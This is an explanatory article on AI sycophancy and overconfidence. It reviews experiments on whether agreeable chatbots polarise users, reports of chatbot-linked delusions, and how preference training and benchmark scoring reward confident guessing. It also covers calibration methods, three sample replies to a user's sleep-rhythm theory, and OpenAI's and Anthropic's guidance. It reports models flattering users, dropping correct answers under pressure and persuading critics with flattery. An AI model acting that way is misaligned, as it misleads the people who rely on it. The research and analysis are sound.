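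The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It agreed with people and flattered them, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices if they had chatted with it. The gap between the two sides was about 1.03 standard deviations among people who hadn't chatted and 0.22 smaller among those who had, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

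When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, 82 percent wrongly predicted that the gap would widen. Part of the effect may come from three tasks with only two options, where people who change their minds at random will also close the gap. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for these tasks, the effect fell to 0.13.

Sycophancy still mattered, because with the extra instructions the share of considerations supporting the user's leaning rose to 77 percent and the gap no longer shrank, though it didn't widen either. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about two thirds of the 54 other models the researchers tested, all of which also raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

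Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it mentioned things people had overlooked. Suppose an assistant gives the woman three reasons to blame the lights and two to doubt that they are the cause. If she had already thought of two of the supporting reasons, she learns only one new reason for her idea and two against it. She should become less sure, even though most of the reply supports her. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

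The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* is a weaker test. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed what people planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the evidence that the AI had no effect is weak. In the comparison between AI advice and no advice, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the AI had no effect as if it had one.

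A comparison of averages can also miss amplification. If the AI made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, the average donation might not change. The experiment does show how far a model adapts to the user. When the researchers asked the model how it would split the money itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

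### Why do the experiments disagree?

The studies differ in what the AI did, what the researchers compared it with and what they measured.

| Experiment | AI's instructions | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | None about which sequences to give | AI that gave random or contradicting sequences | Confidence in a guess | Higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validate the user | Earlier ratings and a chat about pets | Political attitudes | More extreme and certain |
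| Rathje and colleagues | None | Earlier ratings and a chat about pets | Political attitudes | No effect |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chat | No chat | Choices | Moved away from initial leaning |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Make the user feel confident | No chat | Choices | No reliable change |
| Donation experiment | Give advice | No advice | Average donation | No reliable change |

Differences in comparison groups explain much of the conflict. No experiment in the table found that an ordinary assistant amplified people's views compared with not discussing the subject with an AI. Batista and Griffiths compared their ordinary chatbot only with other chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues also had no group without an AI.

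How one-sided the information was may partly explain why agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme but left choices about money and taxes unchanged. The comparison group can't explain this difference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 23 percent of the considerations from even the most supportive chatbot favored the other side. Across their tasks, people moved back less when a larger share of the considerations supported them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts changed attitudes more than praise did. In the number puzzle, where confidence in wrong guesses rose, the confirming chatbot never gave a sequence that counted against the guess.

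The subject probably matters too. People may not have been very attached to their first thoughts about a hypothetical tax bill, but views on abortion are often part of how people see themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy could have stronger effects on such topics.

It also matters which outcome is measured, because confidence and choices can move in different directions. After an ordinary chat, people's certainty that they had made the right choice rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer and by 0.12 on tasks without one. This may not be amplification, since their answers also improved where the researchers could check them, and they became no surer that their initial leaning had been right. But the more supportive chatbot raised certainty further than the ordinary one while reducing errors less, which suggests that some of the extra certainty was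 unwarranted. Atamer and colleagues' finding that an AI's agreement made people surer also concerned confidence.

These results suggest that an assistant could either weaken or strengthen the belief of the woman with the headaches. An ordinary assistant would probably mention screens and poor sleep at some point as possible causes, and she may not have considered them. But its only information about her office comes from her. If she reports only the afternoons when her head hurt, even an impartial assistant will have one-sided evidence. None of these experiments followed someone who returned to the same personal hunch over several weeks.

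### What do reports of delusions show?

The most serious concern is that long conversations with a chatbot could turn a passing idea into a delusion. Chandra and colleagues summarize press reports of such cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, which collects reports like these, had documented almost 300 cases, and journalists had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful death lawsuits.

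Chat transcripts can show who raised an idea first, whether the chatbot endorsed it and whether its wording became firmer over time. According to Chandra and colleagues, the transcripts show that Torres and Brooks both kept spiraling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

A transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Somebody who is becoming delusional may spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness, and may steer every conversation toward the same idea. A chatbot that agrees could be making the delusion worse, or the transcript could just be a record of a delusion that was developing anyway. Sleep loss, drugs and isolation can also contribute, and they may not appear in the transcript.

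The number of reported cases doesn't show whether chatbots contribute to delusions either. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which means many people who develop delusions will have been using it even if it played no part. To estimate the added risk, researchers would need to know how often delusions occur among similar people who don't use chatbots. The reports also come mainly from cases where somebody already suspects the chatbot, and they may leave out users whom a chatbot talked out of a strange idea.

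Simulations avoid some of these problems but don't involve patients. In *Technological folie à deux*, a model played a user whose colleagues hadn't invited him to lunch and who wondered whether they had left him out on purpose. A chatbot replied, and another model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The researchers describe a loop in which each side's messages make the other's more paranoid, and they ran 10 conversations for the pair of models in their main example. They had built confirmation bias into the simulated user, so the result illustrates how the loop could work in someone who already has that bias. It doesn't show how a real person would have responded, or whether a friend's doubts the next day would have broken the loop.

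## Why do assistants sound surer than they should?

When the assistant told the woman that her office lights were "triggering" her headaches, it had no more information about the lights than she did. Assistants sound too certain mainly because training rewards them for giving an answer and for pleasing the reader, and a confident wrong answer can do both. A model's internal confidence often predicts its accuracy better than its wording does.

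### What models learn from text

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection of books, articles and web pages. Much of this text sounds sure, partly because people tend to write about what they know. Someone who doesn't know a scientist's birthday rarely publishes a page to say so, which leaves the model with many examples of writers giving a birthday and few of writers admitting they don't know one.

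In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation shows that the model had no firm answer.

They also prove that a model at this stage will make mistakes even if everything in its training text is true. A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so writing is at least as hard as sorting. Roughly,

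share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives a similar minimum error rate. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model could avoid these mistakes by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but it would then no longer imitate the text faithfully.

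Calibration is usually good at this stage, because training penalizes a model for giving too little probability to the text that comes next. If the model were consistently too sure, lowering its confidence would reduce the penalty. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before the next stage of training to 0.074 after it. These figures describe the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, not how sure its sentences sounded.

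### How preference training can remove hedges

In the next stage, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for the prediction is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two replies are identical except that one is hedged, and 60 percent of people prefer the unhedged one. The formula gives the unhedged reply a score about 0.41 higher. If people can't tell when a hedge is justified, unhedged replies get this advantage whether they are right or wrong.

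A slight preference can then become a strong habit. Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from the original model. With the standard penalty, the odds of plain wording after training are

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the original model hedged half its replies and β is 0.1, the odds of plain wording rise from 1 to about 58. The assistant would then hedge fewer than 2 percent of its replies, even though 40 percent of people preferred the hedged version. Real reward models also respond to accuracy and much else, so this calculation shows only how the habit could arise.

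In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a bias against replies that expressed uncertainty in collections of human choices used to train assistants. Reward models trained on these choices can learn the same bias. The assistants they tested, all since replaced by newer models, rarely hedged, even when they were wrong. When the assistants were told to state their confidence, an average of 47 percent of their confident answers were wrong.

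People also tend to prefer agreement. Lee's Korean essay on why people choose agreeable AI, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. In the study, both people and reward models more often chose replies that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes chose a persuasive, flattering answer over a correct one.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to Lee, OpenAI said one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an existing reward that limited flattery.

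Training a model to be pleasant can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares original models with versions trained to be warmer. It tests each question with and without a wrong belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X," to separate mistakes caused by the belief from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees?

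People usually rate an agreeable assistant more highly than one that challenges them. Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots: one that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. Lee reports that people liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

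The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the affirming one on how much people enjoyed the conversation and how much they thought. This suggests ordinary assistants are already close to what people enjoy. But Hall and Hart didn't test whether anyone made a better decision, and writing more about a problem doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) measured both the assistants' accuracy and people's opinions of them. The study compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. Another had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

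| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on exam questions, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after a user repeatedly disagreed | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Sided with both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

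The first two rows use different questions, so they can't be compared with each other. But the four versions did about equally well on the exam questions, which suggests that the instructions barely changed what the model could answer. The instructions did greatly affect whether it kept its answer when a user objected.

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the version with no special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. A developer who chose between these two versions by user ratings alone would pick the less accurate one.

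That doesn't mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from separate tests and the policy questions had no agreed answer. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. They might have rated it higher if it had disagreed more warmly.

The objective version may have made people less sure of themselves. Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 percent for the version with no special instructions. However, the overall difference among the four versions was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and average changes in confidence did not differ reliably among them.

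In a second study, 198 people used one of the four versions for feedback on two emails they had written. The version made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails, which another AI model graded. Agreeable feedback apparently did little harm on this fairly easy task.

### Do people want even more agreement?

Some evidence suggests that people don't want assistants to become more sycophantic than they already are. In the policy discussions, participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. However, that version's ratings were already high (4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction), which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per group, the study could also have missed a small preference.

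Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. Of those surveyed, 77 percent said they wanted AI to do better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. It is easier to say you want to be corrected than to enjoy it, which may explain why the survey results conflict with the ratings.

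ChatGPT users are divided over sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about it in about 9.5 percent of the online discussions it examined and positive feelings in about 10 percent. Some users valued the reassurance, while one blamed ChatGPT's flattery for leaving them wrongly convinced that a project would succeed. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the discussions are weak evidence about users who haven't.

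Developers could reduce sycophancy. Lee describes simulations by De la Rosa and Madisetti in which eight models talked to simulated users with delusions. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced delusion-affirming replies by 73.8 percent. But a company that makes its assistant less agreeable may lose users to a competitor. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, because people in their experiments trusted and preferred the models that distorted their judgment.

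### Why tests reward guessing

Developers also judge models by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever a model has any chance of being right. With a 20 percent chance, for example, guessing averages 0.2 marks and declining gets zero.

If the test also deducts one mark for a wrong answer, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 marks, and the model does better to decline. In general, if c is the chance of being right and k is the number of marks deducted for an error,

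expected marks from guessing = c − k × (1 − c)

With k = 1, this is above zero only when c is more than 50 percent.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 right.

| Marks for a right answer / wrong answer / "I don't know" | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 60 | 68 |
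| 1 / −1 / 0 | 60 | 36 |

The usual rule ranks the guessing model higher, even though that model gives 32 wrong answers and the other gives none. Of the ten widely used tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of uncertainty might still score below a fair answer with invented facts. Several tests use another language model as the grader, which can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one.

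They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) marks. The penalty is one mark when t is 50 percent, three at 75 percent (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three) and nine at 90 percent. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

Stating the threshold matters because whether a model should answer or decline depends on how serious an error would be, which it can't work out from the question alone. Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties in the main tests that developers already use. A separate honesty test would have little effect if guessing still raised scores on all the others.

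This argument better explains why models answer when they should decline than why their answers sound so sure. On a multiple-choice test, "B, but I'm not certain" usually earns the same mark as "definitely B," so the test neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. People who prefer plain wording do penalize it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two explanations, arguing that tests favor guessing and that preference training rewards confident replies whether or not they are right.

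Kalai and colleagues also didn't train the same model under both scoring rules to measure the rule's effect. Other researchers have come close by changing the reward during training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One method asks the model to state its confidence with each answer and deducts marks when the two don't match. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues used the reward

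reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it says it is 100 percent sure, it loses nothing when right and a full point when wrong, so the average deduction is 0.4. If it says 60 percent, it loses 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.24. No other stated confidence gives a smaller average deduction, so honesty pays best.

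A model rewarded only for calibration could score perfectly by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The first term prevents this by rewarding correct answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

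On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, a model rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, the error was 0.03, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. This is strong evidence that rewarding only correctness causes much of the overconfidence, at least in the small model tested. But the model was trained to state its confidence as a number, and a model could learn to do this while its ordinary sentences stayed just as confident.

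Other training teaches a model to judge its own knowledge, a skill called metacognition. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025), Steyvers, Belém and Smyth trained models on two tasks, rating their confidence in a single answer and choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training improved performance on each task, including on subjects outside the training data, but learning one task didn't help with the other. Training on both together worked better. A model that has learned to give good confidence percentages may therefore still need separate training to use them well in conversation.

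### Training models to match their wording to their confidence

Training can also target how a reply affects its reader. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had one model answer trivia questions and another play a listener who accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. They then trained the first model to prefer replies that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so training favored a confident tone only when the answer was right.

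When people judged the replies, they accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong, and used details and an authoritative tone when it was likely to be right. The models are old, but the training avoided the problem with random hedges, which make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. The method's success depends on how closely the simulated listener resembles real readers, and a listener that accepts answers too easily could train a model to sound persuasive.

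A newer method rewrites the reply afterwards and leaves the model itself unchanged. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start by estimating how sure a reply sounds to different readers. They represent this as a range of readings with an average and a measure of how far readers agree. A formula then adjusts the average to fit how often similar replies have been right:

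adjusted log-odds = w × original log-odds + b

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The researchers choose w and b to fit a set of questions with known answers. For example, setting w to 1 and b to −1.1 divides the odds by three, so a reply that sounds 90 percent sure goes from odds of 9 to odds of 3, or 75 percent. The system then searches a list of hedges for phrases that readers would take to mean about 75 percent, and another model uses them to rewrite the reply.

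If w is positive, the formula keeps replies in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. To improve discrimination, the system can start from a better signal than the original wording, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. At best, it reduced calibration error by 58 percent, which would lower an error of 0.30 to about 0.13. They also measured how surprised readers would be to learn the right answer. This score is worst when a wrong reply sounds confident to nearly everyone, and it improved by up to 66 percent. Both gains were measured on the same kinds of questions used to fit the formula, so gains on other kinds of questions may be smaller.

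The list of hedges is a weak point because language models, not people, judged how sure each phrase sounded. Petridis and colleagues found that models rated most such phrases as somewhat more certain than people do. If the same is true of this list, the rewritten replies would sound less certain to readers than intended.

### Are the newest models still too sure?

In recent tests, the newest models' stated confidence matched their accuracy well on some tasks, such as spotting AI-generated portraits, but poorly on others. These tests score confidence as a number, while users mostly read sentences. A model may give a sensible percentage when asked for one, but still write "the lights are causing your headaches" when not asked. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* says current tools make fewer mistakes but still present them in polished, confident language. Computer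 scientist Dan Klein, who also runs an AI company, told Axios that developers optimize for goals other than truth, such as speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction.

Users can't always find out how uncertain an answer is by challenging it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model tried to persuade them, including with flattery. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4 mini often gave up its answer instead. A model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, so users can't learn much about the original answer from either reaction.

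An assistant can also become better calibrated without changing how it writes if its answers become more accurate. Suppose an assistant always sounds 95 percent sure. If it is right 70 percent of the time, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 25 points, but for a newer version that is right 90 percent of the time, the gap is only 5. Users still can't tell from its tone which answers are wrong, and those who have come to trust it may check less often. The gap may also stay large on questions like the woman's, because even a more capable model has no record of what happens in her office and has to guess.

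## How should an assistant word its certainty about a user's idea?

An assistant should state known facts firmly, say which parts of its reply are guesses and how doubtful they are, and tell the user how to check the idea. Researchers have tested parts of this advice, but mostly on questions with known answers and rarely on people who brought their own theory.

### Three replies to the same message

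A man has a watch that estimates how long he sleeps. He looks through the last 90 nights and counts 18 as bad because he slept less than six hours. He then notices that when he picks every ninth night, six of those ten were bad. He tells an assistant that he has discovered a bodily rhythm unknown to science, and asks how to track it better.

The assistant could echo the idea:

> What a fascinating discovery! Most sleep studies last only a few nights, so they could easily have missed your nine-night rhythm. You could track it better by taking your temperature every morning and marking the nights when your next low is due. Over time, you'll also see how the rhythm affects your mood and energy.

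It could hedge everything:

> It's hard to say. You may have found something, but it could also be a coincidence. The body might have some rhythms longer than a day, though everyone is different, and your watch may not be accurate. You could keep tracking your sleep or speak to a doctor.

Or it could grade each claim separately:

> Some bodily rhythms do last longer than a day, such as the menstrual cycle. You found that six of ten ninth nights were bad, but that could easily be luck if you tried several cycle lengths. Even a real pattern could come from your routine, so I think a rhythm unknown to science is very unlikely. You can check by counting back in nines from those nights, writing down seven earlier dates, and only then looking them up in your watch's records. If just one or two were bad, that's evidence against a nine-night pattern.

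The first reply answers his question and is probably the most pleasant to read. But it treats the rhythm as real from the second sentence on, and the temperature readings would give him more data to find patterns in. The remark about short sleep studies may well be true, but it is there because it fits his idea.

The second reply contains nothing false but is hardly more useful. It expresses as much doubt about whether longer rhythms exist, which nobody disputes, as about his discovery, so he can't tell which to doubt. He could also take "you may have found something" as encouragement.

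The third reply is nearly twice as long as either of the others. This is a drawback, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgment.

### How strong is his evidence?

If one night in five is bad and bad nights fall at random, the chance that at least six of ten chosen nights are bad is only about 0.6 percent, which would give the man good reason to be excited.

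But he didn't choose the nights in advance. A nine-night cycle can start on any of nine nights, and the chance that at least one of the nine possible sets looks this bad is about 6 percent. If he also tried ten cycle lengths, and each was equally likely to produce a pattern this striking, the chance of finding one by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.0064)^(9 × 10) ≈ 0.44

or about 44 percent. This is a rough figure, because the sets of nights overlap and bad nights may come in runs. Still, an impressive pattern can be quite ordinary once we count all the places where he might have found one.

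Even if the pattern is real, his theory also requires that it come from his body rather than his work schedule, and that scientists have missed it. Suppose the pattern has a 10 percent chance of being real, a real pattern has a 20 percent chance of coming from his body, and such a rhythm has a 50 percent chance of being unknown to scientists. The chance that all three hold is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 percent. The assistant can therefore call the whole theory "very unlikely" but say only that the pattern "could easily be luck," a distinction that a single hedge over the whole reply would lose.

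### Matching the certainty to the evidence

The man's records would be the same evidence if he had written "this is probably silly, but," so the assistant's estimate shouldn't depend on how he phrases his idea. In practice it often does, since models are more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer when the user states it as a fact than as a belief.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judge answers to exam and trivia questions better when the wording matches the model's confidence. Applying this finding to a user's personal theory is partly an inference, because the assistant has no record of how often similar theories turn out to be true. It can do the kind of arithmetic above, but it has to guess some of the numbers.

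Some evidence also supports stating well-established facts firmly. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, hedging made people more likely to move away from correct claims. If the assistant hedges about the menstrual cycle, the man may conclude that nobody knows much about long rhythms, which would make his discovery seem more plausible.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of grading claims separately. It describes a tool for reading long AI answers that picks out the doubtful parts, ranks them, explains each doubt and suggests what the reader could do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and a simpler one that only showed confidence cues. They checked answers more efficiently with U-Lens and found the work less demanding. The study was small, though, and the explanations and suggestions may have helped more than the separate marking did. It also measured how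 well people checked text, not whether they became surer of their own ideas.

Before building the tool, the researchers watched 12 people read AI-written text and mark whatever seemed doubtful. The readers doubted single words, whole sentences, and the relations between statements. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. The man's theory is also weak in how its statements connect. Long rhythms exist, and six of his ten nights were bad, but the step from those two facts to a new rhythm is doubtful, and an assistant that assessed only the facts would miss this.

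### Keeping the claim attributed to the user

In the third reply, "you found that six of ten ninth nights were bad" reports his observation, while "your nine-night rhythm," in the first reply, treats his theory as fact. The difference matters because the assistant rereads its earlier replies, and some assistants also save notes about the user for later conversations. An assistant that saved a note that he "has a nine-night sleep rhythm" might plan his calendar around it months later, with no sign that it was a guess. Recording instead that he "suspects a nine-night pattern, not yet checked" would preserve the doubt.

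OpenAI has a similar rule for its GPT models. It wants GPT to separate what the user said from what GPT inferred, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article comparing two versions of OpenAI's guidance. The benefit of this separation for users' beliefs is an inference. It fits the finding that chatbots often accept claims built into a question, but that finding is about what chatbots write and doesn't show how attribution affects readers.

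Attributing an idea to the user also helps when he repeats it as if it were established. A week later the man might write, "Now that we know about my rhythm, should I plan my holidays around it?" The assistant could answer, "You suspect a nine-night pattern, but we haven't checked it yet. What did the older records show?" He has brought no new evidence, so the assistant should be as doubtful as before.

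This principle follows from how evidence adds up. Experiments show that people believe statements more after seeing them several times, but not that a steady assistant would prevent this. Each correction has to mention the rhythm again, which could make the idea more familiar, so it is probably best to keep the correction short and move on to the test.

### Saying what would count against the idea

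The older records make a better test than the coming weeks. If the man expects to sleep badly next Thursday, that expectation may keep him awake, but it couldn't have affected his sleep last year, before he had the theory. Writing down the predicted dates before checking the records also stops him from switching to an eight-night or ten-night cycle when nine doesn't fit.

The test should be able to lower his confidence as well as raise it. Assume that with a real pattern, 60 percent of the predicted nights would be bad, as in his first records, and that with luck alone the figure would be 20 percent. If k of the seven nights were bad, he should multiply the odds of a real pattern by

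3^k × 0.5^(7 − k)

because each bad night is three times as likely with a real pattern, and each good night is half as likely. Starting from a 10 percent chance, the results would be:

| Bad nights out of seven | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the pattern is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 4 | 10 | 53% |
| 5 | 61 | 87% |

Even after five bad nights, he could conclude only that the pattern is probably real. He would then have to compare it with his calendar to find out whether it comes from his body.

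No experiment in the earlier sections tested whether people become less sure of a personal theory when an assistant tells them what would count against it. The nearest evidence is Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guess. That is a reason to prefer a test like the seven dates, which the user picks without knowing how they will turn out, over objections the assistant selects.

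### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it did this because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

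According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't assume they want that based on what it thinks they would like to hear. So the man can request the best case for his rhythm, but the model shouldn't treat his enthusiasm alone as a request.

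*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how far a model should go in questioning what people want. In it, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, then leave the decision to the user. The third reply is compatible with this, since it gives the man a reason for doubt and a way to settle it himself.

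Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the man's sleep records is one of the harder ones because he has collected real data, he isn't deluded, and his idea isn't impossible.

Some of the Spec's instructions are also easier to override than others. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 version's rule against sycophancy as a "user-level" instruction and its advice to express uncertainty as only a "guideline." According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later version that the company has since replaced, users have to override a user-level instruction explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it no longer has to avoid swearing. Under those rules, the model could have dropped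 its hedges when asked for a ghost story, but it couldn't have flattered a user just because they sounded proud.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should admit when it doesn't know something. It also says Claude should not flatter people, and that giving a deliberately vague answer to placate someone or avoid controversy is a failure of honesty. The first of the three replies clearly falls short of this standard. The second does too if it is vague to avoid disappointing the man. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as relying on character and virtue, and OpenAI's document as relying on rules, but their guidance on this question is much the same.

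These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic analyzed conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and Willison quotes the results on his weblog. It found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions. In both, people often care a great deal about the answer and can't easily check it.

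### Would people put up with it?

In experiments, people were less willing to keep using an assistant that hedged in the first person or usually sounded unsure. This is a good objection to the second reply, but a weaker one to the third, where the assistant says "I think" once, about the claim that most needs it. The assistant could also give a probability, which people don't seem to hold against an advisor, though "about 1 percent" would make a rough guess look like a measurement. Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so users might still learn to skip even well-placed hedges after a few months.

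The man may also dismiss the assistant's disagreement, as people tended to do in the experiment with dilemmas. A bare "I doubt it" would be easy to dismiss. His own sleep records would be harder to dismiss, which is one argument for giving him a test instead of a verdict. Giving reasons can work too, since a model that used facts to argue against conspiracy theories reduced people's belief in them. But he probably won't enjoy disagreement as much as agreement, as Hall and Hart's comparison of chatbots suggests.

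Telling the man about the older records doesn't restrict his freedom to explore his idea. This answers a more principled objection, that he is entitled to explore it without an assistant policing him. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the company to letting people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions."

 The third reply leaves him free to go on, and it gives him the quickest way to find out whether he should.

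The objection does limit how often the assistant should raise its doubts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI doesn't want GPT to turn a request for help into a lecture nobody asked for. One example is a user who once asked GPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse but now wants a lava cake. OpenAI thinks GPT should ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little, and that it would be wrong either to place the order straight away or to refuse. Similarly, once the man who proposed the nine-night rhythm has heard the case against it, the assistant can help him draw a chart without repeating that case, as long as it doesn't label the chart "your nine-night rhythm." But the warning is worth repeating if he plans to skip his heart medicine on "good" nights.

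Fiction and brainstorming need different rules because nobody is asking what is true. If the man wants a short story about a doctor who discovers a nine-night rhythm, hedges would spoil it. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution likewise cover sincere statements, but not role-play, brainstorming or a persuasive essay that the user requested. If he wants to brainstorm, the assistant can list ten possible causes of the bad nights and say once that they are untested, instead of putting "perhaps" before each. The ordinary rules apply again when he asks which of the ten is the real cause.

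### Telling the model not to simply agree

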